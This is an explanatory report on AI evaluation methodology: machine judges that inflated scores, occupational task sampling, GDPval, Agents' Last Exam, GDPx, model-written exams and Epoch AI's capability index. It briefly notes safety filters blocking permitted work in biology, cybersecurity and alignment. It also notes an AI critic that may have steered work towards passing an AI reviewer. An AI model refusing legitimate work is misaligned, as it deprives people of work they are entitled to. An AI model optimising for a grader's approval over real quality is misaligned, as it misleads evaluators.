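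The organisers calibrated a single threshold on four older models, adjusting it until the judge accepted about as many deliverables as people had. They then used the same threshold for two newer models that were not part of the calibration. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Score from people | Score from machine judge | Projects people accepted | Projects the judge accepted |
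|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% | 32 of 960 | about 29 of 960 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 15 of 240 | 43 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 20 of 240 | 45 of 240 |

The judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times the human score. For Opus 4.8, it was 2.3 times the human score at this threshold and about 2.5 times across the range of thresholds the organisers considered reasonable. People had rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge accepted, so a company that relied on the judge's approval would have received unacceptable work about two-thirds of the time.

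The judge did put the two new models in the right order and well above the older ones. Its ranking of all the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. But it put Opus 4.8 only two projects ahead of GPT-5.5, while people put it five ahead.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated scores to the difficulty of judging. To assess a 3D model or a video project properly, a judge has to operate professional software, which current agents are especially bad at. A machine judge therefore tends to have the same weaknesses as the AI models it grades, and it may never detect that a good-looking image does not match the underlying 3D model.

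This is plausible, but the calibration could also have contributed. Older models often failed in obvious ways, with missing or corrupted files, so a threshold that worked for them may have been too lenient for complete work with subtler faults. The new harness may have made this worse, because its AI critic sent work back until it passed, which favours deliverables that look good to an AI reviewer. Running the newer models without the critic and grading their work again would help separate these explanations.

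### Why false approvals matter so much

Machine judges are attractive because they are fast and cheap, and evaluators can run the same judge again next year. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judges that compare two answers and judges that score a single answer. It warns that scores are likely to change more than comparisons when the judge model changes, which is a reason to trust a machine judge's rankings more than its scores.

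Machine judges also have known biases. They tend to favor longer answers, answers with lists and their own answers, and swapping the order of two answers can change the verdict. Evaluators can correct for some of these biases, but they are unlikely to find every bias.

A judge that errs equally often on good and bad work can still badly distort a low score. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good work and wrongly accepts 10% of bad work. If half of a model's work is good, the judge accepts 45% + 5% = 50% of it, which is the true score. If only 5% is good, the judge accepts 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, nearly three times the true score. RLI has been in the second situation from the start, because most AI work on it still fails.

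If evaluators know both error rates, they can work backwards from 14% to 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these rates to calculate the score. But the rates have to hold for the model being tested, and on RLI they did not. The judge wrongly accepted at most about 3% of the older models' bad work, since it accepted only about 3% of their work in total. For GPT-5.5, it wrongly accepted at least 28 of 225 bad deliverables, or 12%. A correction based on the older models would have left most of the error uncorrected.

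### How many expert grades a machine judge can replace

Because error rates change, evaluators need some new expert grades for each new model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a machine judge can reduce the number of expert grades needed.

In their setup, each output is either acceptable or not, and the experts' verdict counts as the truth. Experts grade a random sample of outputs, and the machine judge grades the same sample and a much larger set of others. Evaluators then correct the judge's average score on the larger set by the average difference between the experts' and the judge's scores on the shared sample. For example, if the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 outputs, but its acceptance rate is 8 percentage points higher than the experts' on the 200 outputs that both graded, the corrected estimate is 62%.

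This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. Its precision is limited because the correction comes from only *n* outputs, and grading more outputs by machine does not make the correction any more certain. Even with unlimited machine grades, the *n* expert grades are worth at most

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other method that is right on average can do better with the same information.

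Let *b* be the model's true success rate and *a* the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the experts. By the main theorem, if 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, then ρ² is at most one half. A machine judge can then at most double the effective number of expert grades, so it can save at most half of the grades otherwise needed. The condition *a* ≤ *b* represents a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades. This comparison makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

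Suppose that 950 of a model's 1,000 outputs are good, and that the judge agrees with the experts on 95% of the 1,000. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 50 failures, and its 50 mistakes are all good outputs that it wrongly rejects. Half of its 100 rejections are then wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades, ρ², is about 0.47, so using the judge makes each expert grade as informative as 1.9 expert grades alone. Evaluators who would otherwise need 400 expert grades need about 211.

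If the judge instead misses 25 failures and wrongly rejects 25 good outputs, ρ² falls to about 0.22. Each expert grade is as informative as only 1.29 grades without the judge, so evaluators need about 310 expert grades. This judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but so would a judge that accepted everything, and its verdicts would be useless.

In practice, AI judges often fell short of the theoretical limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings with leading models as judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions. The savings exceeded a factor of two only when the model under test was far weaker than the judge, and on MMLU they were often well below that. Letting the judge express its uncertainty instead of answering yes or no helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for the strongest models.

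A weak judge can also rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more. If evaluators use the judge's answers as the answer key, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because a model loses a point for each question it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models, when a judge with 79% accuracy on MMLU badly scrambled the order of the top ten. The judges for RLI and EuroExec ranked models much better. RLI's judge could compare each deliverable with a professional's finished work, so it did not have to produce a correct answer itself.

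### When machine judges save expert time

The factor-of-two theorem does not apply to RLI because no model has yet succeeded on half of the projects, but the general formula does. If the judge accepted all 15 of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that people accepted, along with 28 others, ρ² would be about 0.31 and each human grade would be worth 1.44 grades used without the judge. Even under this favourable assumption, evaluators could save at most about 42 of the 137 hours of human grading.

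Savings can be much larger when checking is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model it grades, the upper limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of 20. A judge might achieve this when it has a reliable reference answer, or when developers have enough expert grades to train it for one kind of work. Machine judges can also save a lot of time on older or cheaper models, which many companies use, because a frontier model can judge them more accurately.

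A judge can be less accurate when evaluators only want to know which version of a model is better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studied how to pick out the best few models in a group. Correcting a cheap judge's bias found most of them and cost less than using a frontier judge, although the frontier judge found them all. A developer comparing weekly versions of the same agent could reasonably use a machine judge and save the experts for the final candidates.

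Evaluators could also use a machine judge to choose which outputs to check first. On RLI, they could grade the 43 GPT-5.5 deliverables that the judge accepted and a random 60 of the 197 it rejected, which would mean grading 103 deliverables instead of 240. If they accepted 15 of the 43 and none of the 60, there would be at least 15 successes and, with 95% confidence, no more than 23. The total could exceed 15 because the judge might have rejected good work that nobody checked. The automation rate would then be between 6.3% and 9.6%, which is precise enough to show that GPT-5.5 fails most projects, but not whether it is better or worse than Opus 4.8.

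## Sampling tasks from many occupations

The Remote Labor Index draws on the job categories of one freelance marketplace. Other researchers have used the US government's much longer catalogue of occupations to cover a broader range of work. This catalogue is the closest thing to a sampling frame for paid work, although the government did not design it for testing AI.

### O*NET as a sampling frame

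The catalogue is called O*NET (Occupational Information Network), and the US Department of Labor updates it regularly. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counts 18,796 task statements across 923 occupations in version 29.2. A typical statement is one sentence long. One for tax preparers describes working out what a client owes, "using adding machines or personal computers", and filling in the forms. O*NET also records whether a task is core to the job and how often workers do it, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Evaluators could weight tasks by frequency, so that a daily task counts for more than an annual one.

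Before a model can attempt the task described in a task statement, someone has to find or invent a particular case. The statement about tax returns, for example, covers millions of real returns and includes no client, figures or standard for success.

The catalogue also has gaps. It is slow to include new kinds of work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from O*NET and the related federal classification of occupations, but had to add four new fields and extend seven others. Each statement belongs to one occupation, so a merger that needs agreement between a lawyer, an accountant and a personnel officer appears only in fragments. The statements also leave out tacit context, such as which client dislikes surprises or which old spreadsheet nobody trusts.

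Researchers often combine O*NET with US wage and employment data. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) notes that these data mainly cover employees in the formal economy. Self-employed people, including freelancers like those whose work the Remote Labor Index draws on, therefore get little weight. Lists of occupations also leave out the unpaid tasks people use general models for, such as understanding a medical letter.

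Most researchers then remove the tasks that a computer can't do, usually by asking a language model to identify them. *Future of Work with AI Agents* kept 2,131 tasks that people can finish on a computer and do more than once a month. An MIT group started from the same version of O*NET, asked GPT-4 which tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%, and kept 11,768. Because the filters differ this much, readers need to know which one was used to interpret a claim that AI can do some percentage of "O*NET tasks".

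O*NET can also help evaluators see what existing benchmarks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 test tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto O*NET occupations. Sun and colleagues grouped digital work into 55 fields and found that 16 major benchmarks together missed 13 of them.

### 60,000 ratings by workers

The MIT group has tested models on more of the catalogue than anyone else. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write six realistic cases for each of the 11,768 tasks. Each case was about 150 words and had to contain everything needed to complete the task in writing. GPT-5 also checked the cases, and the group dropped 232 tasks with too few valid cases.

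In March 2026, Mertens and colleagues published preliminary results for over 3,000 tasks, with more than 17,000 ratings. By July they had 60,845 ratings of answers from 41 models on 6,648 tasks.

The raters were US residents on Prolific, an online survey platform, who reported at least six months of experience in the occupation. Each rater picked a task from their own job and confirmed that the case was realistic and representative. They then rated answers from five models, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible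 times and similar problems.

This method uses little of each worker's time. Answers could be up to 700 words long, so a rater had to read at most about 3,650 words, which takes roughly 15 minutes at an ordinary reading speed. At that rate, reading all roughly 12,000 cases and their answers would take about 3,000 hours, somewhat more than METR spent timing people for its first 170 tasks.

Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share that were at least minimally sufficient ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a written part. These averages include models dating back to 2023. Among the best models at each date, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter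 of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The larger sample changed some of the results. In March, Mertens and colleagues estimated that success on three- to four-hour tasks had risen from about 50% to 65% over the same period. The July curve implies a rise from about 58% to 68%, so the early models now look better and progress looks slower. The group expects success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues, but calls this an upper bound because growth in computing may slow.

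### Sudden waves or a rising tide

The study's main claim is that a model's success hardly depends on how long a task takes. This conflicts with METR's time horizon, which comes from tasks where success falls quickly with length. Mertens and colleagues call METR's pattern "crashing waves", because a new model goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. They call their own pattern a "rising tide", because models improve at short and long tasks together.

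The table uses the study's fitted curve for all models. The last column instead assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as it did in the MIT group's reanalysis of METR's data. Both curves give a success rate of about 60% for the median task, which is 2 hours 45 minutes long.

| Time a person needs | Success on the MIT group's curve | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 82% |
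| 1 hour | 63% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 48% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 30% |

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. Some of METR's tasks take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed the slope. Raters might have misjudged how long tasks take, but their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. The curves for individual models were also much flatter than METR's. The group thinks the kind of work matters more, since METR mostly uses software and research tasks with definite answers.

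That can't be the whole explanation, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT study was almost the same as the average for all jobs. The format of the tasks probably contributed. One task in ten supposedly takes a person at least 25 hours, yet the whole brief fits in 150 words and an acceptable answer in 700. This format leaves out much of what makes such a job long, such as finding the facts, working through files and correcting mistakes. The MIT group argues that the word limit rarely mattered, because 84% of answers were under 600 words, but models told to be brief may leave out the difficult parts.

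Rater errors would also flatten the curve. Suppose raters accept a third of bad answers and reject a fifth of good ones. A success rate that really falls from 82% to 30% would then appear to fall only from 72% to 47%. Nobody has measured the actual error rates, but a worker who spends a few minutes on an answer can easily miss a wrong figure.

Success on the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete projects, was also unrelated to project length. At OpenAI, however, agents succeeded less often on longer research tasks. Length may predict difficulty well among similar technical tasks but poorly across a mixture of jobs.

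The dispute also affects what a doubling time means. The MIT group estimates that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's figure. But the group's curve is so flat that raising success from 60% to 62% is enough to double that length, while with METR's slope it would take a rise to about 67%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

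### GDPval and the hour-long comparison

OpenAI's GDPval covers far fewer occupations, but its experts examine each piece of work much more closely. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks in O*NET were digital. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

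The people who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. They based each task on work they had done and supplied the request, any files and a finished deliverable. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Most are probably shorter, since *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public ones.

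A professional from the same occupation spends an hour on each comparison, ranking unlabelled deliverables, one of which is a human expert's. The comparisons aren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The automated grader is much cheaper and agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other, but OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them.

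GPT-4o's work was as good as or better than the professional's in 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, reached 47.6%. Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark* reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 70% in December 2025.

More recent scores mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It compares different models' deliverables on the 220 public tasks. The first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The results are Elo ratings, in which a model with a lead of *d* points is expected to win a share of comparisons equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 and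 Claude Opus 5 at 1,824. Fable should therefore win about 54% of their comparisons, though the gap was within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads the table at 1,866.

systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains that the second version uses human work to anchor the scale, but an Elo rating still does not show how often a professional would find a serious mistake.

GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 44 occupations. With five tasks per occupation, a 50% success rate in one occupation has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The full set has at least 30 tasks per occupation, which reduces the error to about 9 points. GDPval can show that models are improving at professional work overall, but the public tasks are too few to show whether models are better at accounting than at nursing.

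Snorkel AI, a company that builds datasets for AI, has since written 83 more tasks in 36 other occupations. The median task takes four hours, and tasks typically come with six files instead of one. But GDPval excludes work that depends on tacit knowledge, confidential personal information, proprietary software or conversations with other people. It also gives models all the context in the prompt, and they did worse in an experiment where OpenAI supplied less.

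### Agents' Last Exam and work that code can score

Sun and colleagues built Agents' Last Exam to get GDPval's realistic projects without its grading costs. They used a small OpenAI model to screen O*NET for digital work and grouped what remained into fields broader than occupations. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 of these fields. More than 250 experts contributed, many by uploading projects that had taken them days or weeks. Engineers then turned each project into a test with its own scoring program, and other experts checked the reference output and the scoring limits.

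In a manufacturing task, for example, the program gives a score of zero if the cutting tool would collide with anything. Otherwise, it measures how closely the finished surface matches the design. Some tasks need an AI judge to look at a video or an image, but the judge answers only narrow yes-or-no questions, and code combines the answers.

Once the scoring program exists, testing a new model costs little. Running GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software on the roughly 150 public tasks cost about $570. By contrast, testing one model on GDPval's public tasks takes 1,980 expert comparisons.

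But the scoring method also determines which work can be included. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is nothing definite to compare the result with. Reproducing an existing game is suitable, since a program can play both versions with the same moves and compare what happens. The same rule excludes a marketing campaign that has to be original, or a legal strategy that depends on which risks a client will accept. An expert can sometimes make such work checkable by specifying the result in detail, but that requires the expert to make many of the decisions that are part of the job.

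The 55 fields are therefore covered only in part. A field counts as covered if it has any tasks at all, and the part of the public set designed to represent every field has one task per field. Testing many fields still shows how performance varies between them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar strengths, averaging roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and under 25% in education. When the researchers classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because the model lacked specialist knowledge.

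In June 2026 the best combination of model and software fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks, and almost every combination failed all of the hardest ones. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2%. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* shows 75.8%, which Google DeepMind reported in November for one of its own models, but that figure is an average score that includes partial credit. Such averages can be much higher than the share of tasks fully completed. In June, GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% on the easiest group of tasks but fully completed only 38.1% of them.

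### Should evaluators test models where they matter most?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and AI, thinks GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their tasks in the wrong way. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that in many jobs a frontier model isn't worth its price. They conclude that evaluators who want to track the frontier should concentrate on the areas where the best models will make the most difference. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 14 specialist data suppliers. It covers eleven areas, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and AI research, and deliberately leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

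This is a reasonable use of scarce expert time, because evaluators learn almost nothing from a task that every model can already do. GDPx is hard enough that the best model scored only 12% when the benchmark came out on 1 November. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The standard error of Astra's score could be as large as 2.7 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Safety filters also lowered both scores by blocking some of the work in biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

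SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the argument. It publishes its detailed GDPx results in a paid newsletter, and the same article advertises jobs on the next version. It also decided which areas matter most, and several of its choices, such as chip design and quantitative trading, are ones a firm specialising in semiconductors and their investors would be expected to favour. None of this makes the argument wrong.

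The case for a broader sample is that nobody knows in advance where models will matter. If evaluators test only the areas they expect to be important, they can't discover that they were wrong. Government work may justify few expensive queries today, but the price of a given level of ability tends to fall. A model that is too expensive for a benefits office one year may handle its letters the next, and mistakes there could affect many people who never chose to use AI. A broad sample also shows weaknesses that GDPx would miss, such as the low scores in education.

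GDPval selects occupations by pay but gives each one the same number of public tasks, and Agents' Last Exam is designed to include every field regardless of its size, so neither samples in proportion to the economy. *JobBench* (2026) covers 35 occupations in which workers said they wanted automation, ranked by economic importance. It keeps a task only if several agents' attempts together meet more than 90% of the grading requirements. This filter helps remove impossible requirements, but it also removes work that no current agent can do, which an evaluator looking for the limits of frontier models would most want to find.

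A developer comparing its newest model with a rival's can learn more from GDPx, while a labour ministry needs something closer to the MIT study. Neither is much use for the other purpose.

### Exams written by models

Covering many occupations would take almost no effort if models could write the tasks as well as attempt them. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings Institution working paper, tried this with about 2,000 core O*NET tasks in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. They first asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what files and software an exam for each task would need. Only 149 tasks, about 7%, were suitable for an exam that used just text and data, without tools.

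For each of these tasks, a model wrote the instructions, made up the data, specified the submission format, produced an answer key and wrote a program to score the exam. It also checked its own exam for missing images and invented websites, and checked that the exam made sense overall. The answer key had to get full marks from the scoring program. Claude produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for only 16%. In one rejected exam, a computer programmer was supposed to fix a faulty program but only had to report whether the tests had passed.

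Thirteen models took the exams, and the leading ones had median scores of about 70% to 80%. Average scores rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those released in 2025. Some of that gain came from newer models following the submission format more often. GPT-4o failed to submit a valid answer 49% of the time, often because it explained how to do the exam instead of doing it, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed less than 2% of the time.

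The difficulty of the exams also depended heavily on which model wrote them. On 13 tasks where all three models had written a valid exam, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72% on Gemini's versions, 54% on its own and 26% on o3's. A score of 70% is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can do the job. Scores may be more useful for judging which of two models is better, since the models' relative positions were fairly similar whichever model had written the exam. There was some evidence that models did better on their own exams, but it was clear only for o3.

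The automatic checks can't show that an answer key is right, because a key with a mistake in its tax calculation gets full marks from a scoring program with the same mistake. Experts would still have to confirm the answers, decide whether the exam tests the work it claims to test, and set a human baseline. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had not yet done any of this, but suggest having experts examine a random sample and hiring freelancers to take the exams.

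That would not take very long. Of the exams Claude wrote for the 149 tasks, 123 were valid. If two specialists each spent an hour checking every exam and two workers each spent 90 minutes taking it, the total would be 615 hours. Evaluators could then test new models without further expert work until the exams became too easy. The MIT study uses a lighter version of this process, in which GPT-5 writes each case and a worker confirms that it is realistic. The other 93% of tasks are harder because their exams would need images, specialised software or other people, and an expert would have much more to check.

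## Epoch AI's benchmark index compared with its hand-graded office work

If a model's abilities all rose and fell together, evaluators could run a few computer-scored tests and infer how well it does everything else, without sampling hundreds of occupations. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for about half of the differences in people's scores. Epoch AI found a similar pattern among AI models and built an index on it. Its staff also grade models by hand on work from their own office, which gives a rough check on how far the index can be trusted.

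### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even when the models have not taken the same tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

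score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual datasets. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to the capability range of the newest models.

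| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |
| 175 | 91% | nearly 100% |

ARC-AGI separates models very well between 140 and 150 on the index, but hardly at all above 170. WeirdML separates models less sharply in the middle of the range but continues to separate them at higher scores.

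A program estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so nobody at Epoch AI decides how hard a benchmark is. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

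The index needs little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind it, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation took a few seconds. A model can now join the index with as few as four benchmark scores, and the formula then predicts its results on all the other benchmarks.

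### How much one factor explains

The predictions are mostly good. Ho and colleagues found that R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the predictions' accuracy, because the program had used the same scores to fit the index.

METR's time horizon is a harder test of the index, since it comes from different tasks and took thousands of hours of skilled work to measure. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checked it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Their formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, compared with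 METR's first estimate of about five minutes, and about three hours for GPT-5, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes. Someone who only wanted a rough idea of a new model's time horizon could have estimated it from the index without running METR's tasks on it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same question. This method finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. That share is smaller than the R² figures suggest, perhaps because this analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023 and so covered a narrower range of models. Half may still be an overestimate, because many scores were missing and the analysis filled them in with the scores of similar models, which tends to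 make the data look more regular.

The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but easy to interpret. Models ranked high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks, and low if they were good at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the index's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

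Two explanations could account for the large common factor. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever improves it makes them better at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, which all improve because customers want them and developers work on each one. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations. It considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the second, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

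Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have one deep ability or developers improve each ability separately, but the difference matters to evaluators. In the first case, a model that scores higher on the index has also improved at work nobody has tested. In the second, a higher score indicates improvement only at other things developers have worked on, and a task nobody trained for could stay just as hard while the index rises.

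Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark they have not seen and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. The common factor is therefore well established for the kinds of tasks that become benchmarks, but much less so for other tasks.

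### Why the index is weaker among close rivals

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different types.

But these correlations depend heavily on which models are compared. METR's data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Suppose a test score is the sum of a common ability, which varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a skill specific to that test, which varies with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between two such tests is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.80. If only the leading models are compared, and their common ability has a standard deviation of 2 points while their test-specific skills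 still vary by 5, the correlation falls to 4/(4 + 25), or 0.14.

A test that is easy to score can therefore separate this year's models from last year's very well but be nearly useless for choosing between the two best. The leading models now have very similar scores. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) listed five models from three companies between 166 and 169 on the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, a gap equal to about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate.

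When models are this close, the choice of tests can decide which one comes first. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists seven benchmarks on which both models have a percentage score. Astra averages 67.3% and Fable 64.4%. Astra's lead comes from two tests, AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench Science, where it is 10 and 12 points ahead. Without them, Fable averages 73.4% and Astra 73.0%.

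### Three versions of one index in a week

Artificial Analysis, the company that runs GDPval-AA, also publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks. In September 2026 it revised the index twice in seven days, soon after GPT-6 Astra came out. The Turkish news site TRT Haber reported the scores.

| Version | What changed | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Version in use when Astra came out | 66 | 61 |
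| 4.2, four days later | New tests added, GPQA Diamond removed | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA added | 53 | 53 |

Fable went from a clear lead to a tie, although neither model had changed. Improvado, a software company that compared the two models for its customers, also reports the tie at 53. Removing GPQA Diamond probably had little effect, since the leading models scored within a few points of each other on that test. The new tests must have caused most of the change, and Journal du Net's figures support this, with Astra ahead on both Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench.

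Each revision was reasonable. GPQA Diamond had saturated, and Artificial Analysis said progress was too fast to wait for its planned larger update. It also raised the share of private tests from 20% to 45% to guard against memorised answers. But these reasons don't show that 53–53 is more accurate than 66–61. The first version gave more weight to things Fable was good at, and there is no neutral mixture of tests to compare the two versions with, for the same reason that there is no agreed list of tasks to sample from.

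Artificial Analysis chooses its mixture of benchmarks directly. Epoch AI's index also depends on the mixture, though less obviously. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily in half and entering the halves separately would make that benchmark count roughly twice.

The tie also hides differences a customer would care about. Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task on version 4.3, and Fable cost $7.63. Fable did better on knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra did better on workflow automation and command-line software work. In November, the ranking of their successors again depended on a setting. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum reasoning effort, but that one step lower the top models were tied at 62.

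### Testing models on Epoch AI's own work

Testing whether the index reflects performance on office work requires grading office work. Anson Ho, the lead author of the paper behind the index, made a first attempt in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how he tried to hand three of his tasks to AI agents, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. He asked them to copy an interactive website for an economic model, write a newsletter article, and transfer a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents failed at all three. Ho had picked tasks he expected to be difficult for AI, but the transfer is dull work that takes him about two hours. He gave an agent only a 10% chance of managing it by the end of 2026.

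The Epoch Automation Reports are a larger version of this experiment. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

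Epoch AI's staff graded the results by hand against rubrics that list the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Epoch AI's job advert *Researcher, Evaluations* describes a role in which one researcher chooses the tasks, designs the rubrics and assesses each new model. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model, and any lower score is a failure. This is unusually clear for a benchmark score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if an employee had submitted any of the models' work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision.

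An average score doesn't show how many tasks a model could take over. A model that met 65% of the requirements on every task would average 65% but couldn't take over any of them. If a model instead did seven of the 11 tasks perfectly and failed the other four completely, it would average 64%, and Epoch AI could hand over seven tasks. The models tested were much closer to the first case.

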